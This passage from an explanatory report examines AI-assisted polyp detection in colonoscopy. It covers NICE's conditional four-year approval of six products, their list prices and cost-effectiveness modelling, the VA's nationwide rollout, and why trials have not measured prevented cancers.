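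None of the three panels appears to have changed its position by early December 2026. AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* still gave no recommendation in November 2025, and the association had planned to update the original within one to two years. Sultan wants better software first. In a press release quoted by Patient Care Online (2025), she said, "Right now, AI is detecting easy-to-detect lesions," called the current products version 1.0 and asked for version 4.0.

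The veterans' study came out more than a year after the guidelines. It makes the gain in ADR more certain but has no data on prevented cancers. The BMJ panel plans to revise its advice if new trials substantially alter its conclusions about cancer, deaths or burdens, or if better evidence on patients' preferences appears. A study that measures only ADR may therefore not lead to a revision.

### Britain's four-year evidence period

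In March 2026, NICE allowed the National Health Service (NHS) to use six products for four years, on condition that the companies collect the missing evidence.

| NICE's decision | Products |
|---|---|
| Usable for detection while companies gather evidence | CADDIE, CAD EYE, ENDO-AID, EndoScreener, GI Genius, MAGENTIQ-COLO |
| More research needed first | Argus, Discovery, EMIS, ENDOANGEL |

The trials of Argus, Discovery and EMIS had not shown a statistically significant rise in ADR, and NICE had no price for ENDOANGEL. It seems to have had no price for CADDIE at first either. NICE's draft *Evidence generation plan* (November 2025) covered only five products, and Odin supplied CADDIE's prices during the consultation.

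NICE restricts all the products to research use in people with diagnosed Lynch syndrome or inflammatory bowel disease, and to research use when predicting a polyp's type. It did not extend the restriction to familial adenomatous polyposis. Its experts expected the software to work normally in people with this condition, because their polyps look the same as other people's and are only more numerous.

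The committee accepted that CADe raises ADR but considered it uncertain whether it helps detect large adenomas, advanced adenomas or SSLs. The companies must therefore report ADR by polyp type and size, changes in how doctors manage patients, and rates of post-colonoscopy cancer. The draft plan also included the number of polyps removed and the share of patients referred for surveillance. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* describes randomized trials as the preferred way to compare treatments. NICE will check progress every year and withdraw the guidance if the companies don't meet its conditions.

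### What CADe costs

NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2026) gives these list prices, which hospitals can negotiate:

| Product | Price |
|---|---|
| GI Genius | £29,000, or £1,500 a month |
| ENDO-AID | £29,916 including tax, then £3,189 a year for maintenance |
| MAGENTIQ-COLO | €30,000, or €1,000 a month |
| EndoScreener | £9,750 a year, free after four years |
| CADDIE | £9,028, plus £7,126 a year (five-year contract) |
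| CAD EYE | Confidential |

CADDIE costs little per patient when a hospital uses it for many colonoscopies. NICE's assessment group estimated that it costs £10.45 per colonoscopy, while the average lifetime cost per patient in the group's model, without AI, was about £3,170. Five years of CADDIE cost about £44,700 in total, so the estimate implies roughly 850 colonoscopies a year per system. A hospital that does half as many would pay about twice as much for each.

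The model measured benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. All nine products with enough data came out as cost-effective, and eight as both cheaper and more effective than colonoscopy without AI. But the differences were tiny. For CADDIE, the net benefit, including the money saved, was worth 0.008 QALYs per patient, or about three days in full health. At the £20,000 to £30,000 that NICE is usually willing to pay for a QALY, each product had only about a 50% chance of being cost-effective, so the model gives little basis for choosing between buying CADe and not buying it.

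Surveillance patients were a possible exception, with a net benefit of 0.100 QALYs from CADDIE, compared with 0.002 in screening. The surveillance figure may not hold up because it is based on one subgroup in a trial by the manufacturer.

Several simplifications could change the answer. Where separate data were lacking, as for CADDIE, the modelers assumed that the software helps as much with advanced adenomas as with small ones, which probably overstates the benefit. They also left out the extra surveillance that follows when an endoscopist finds several polyps. But the model also omits SSLs and assumes that all later colonoscopies are done without AI, although patients would presumably benefit from CADe at those too. Some committee members noted that even minor changes to the inputs could reverse the conclusion.

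### Buying before the cancer evidence is in

The VA decided to equip all its facilities without waiting for data on cancer. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that the VA relied on the ADR results and its survey of endoscopists. The facilities have about 155 endoscopy units and do about 240,000 colonoscopies a year.

If CADe raised the adenoma detection rate by 4.9 percentage points, doctors would find adenomas in almost 12,000 more veterans each year. If the microsimulation's ratios applied to veterans, about 160 of each year's patients would avoid cancer over the next decade, and about 9,300 more would come under surveillance. Veterans differ from the Europeans in the model, so these figures indicate only the rough scale of the benefit and the added surveillance.

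Kim's practice in Denver has used GI Genius in its affiliated hospitals, where doctors can choose when to switch it on, but by April 2025 the practice had decided not to install it in its own endoscopy centers.

### Why no trial has measured cancer

Post-colonoscopy cancer is so rare that a trial would have to be enormous. The sample-size formula used earlier for ADR gives these numbers for the effects in the microsimulation:

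| Ten-year effect per 10,000 people | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|
| Post-colonoscopy cancers fall from 34 to 23 | about 37,000 |
| All colorectal cancers fall from 82 to 71 | about 98,000 |
| Deaths from colorectal cancer fall from 15 to 13 | about 550,000 |

Shinozaki and colleagues pooled 48 randomized trials with about 39,000 patients in total, roughly half the number needed for even the smallest of these comparisons.

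NICE's experts mentioned that a study of one product is already collecting data on post-colonoscopy cancer, but the guidance doesn't name the study. Four years may be too short to show whether CADe prevents these cancers. If they appeared at an even rate, about 10 per 10,000 patients would develop one within three years without CADe, and a trial would need more than 120,000 patients per group to detect a one-third reduction.

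The VA's random allocation of devices could also help show whether CADe prevents cancer. The study includes about 35,000 colonoscopies at facilities that had just received CADe and 75,000 from the same period at facilities without it. Researchers could follow those patients through their medical records. If veterans had the cancer rates in the microsimulation, and the benefit shrank in line with the smaller gain in ADR, a ten-year follow-up would have roughly an even chance of detecting the benefit. Differences between facilities would lower those odds. So would the VA's decision to buy devices for everyone, because patients in both groups will now have CADe at their next colonoscopy.
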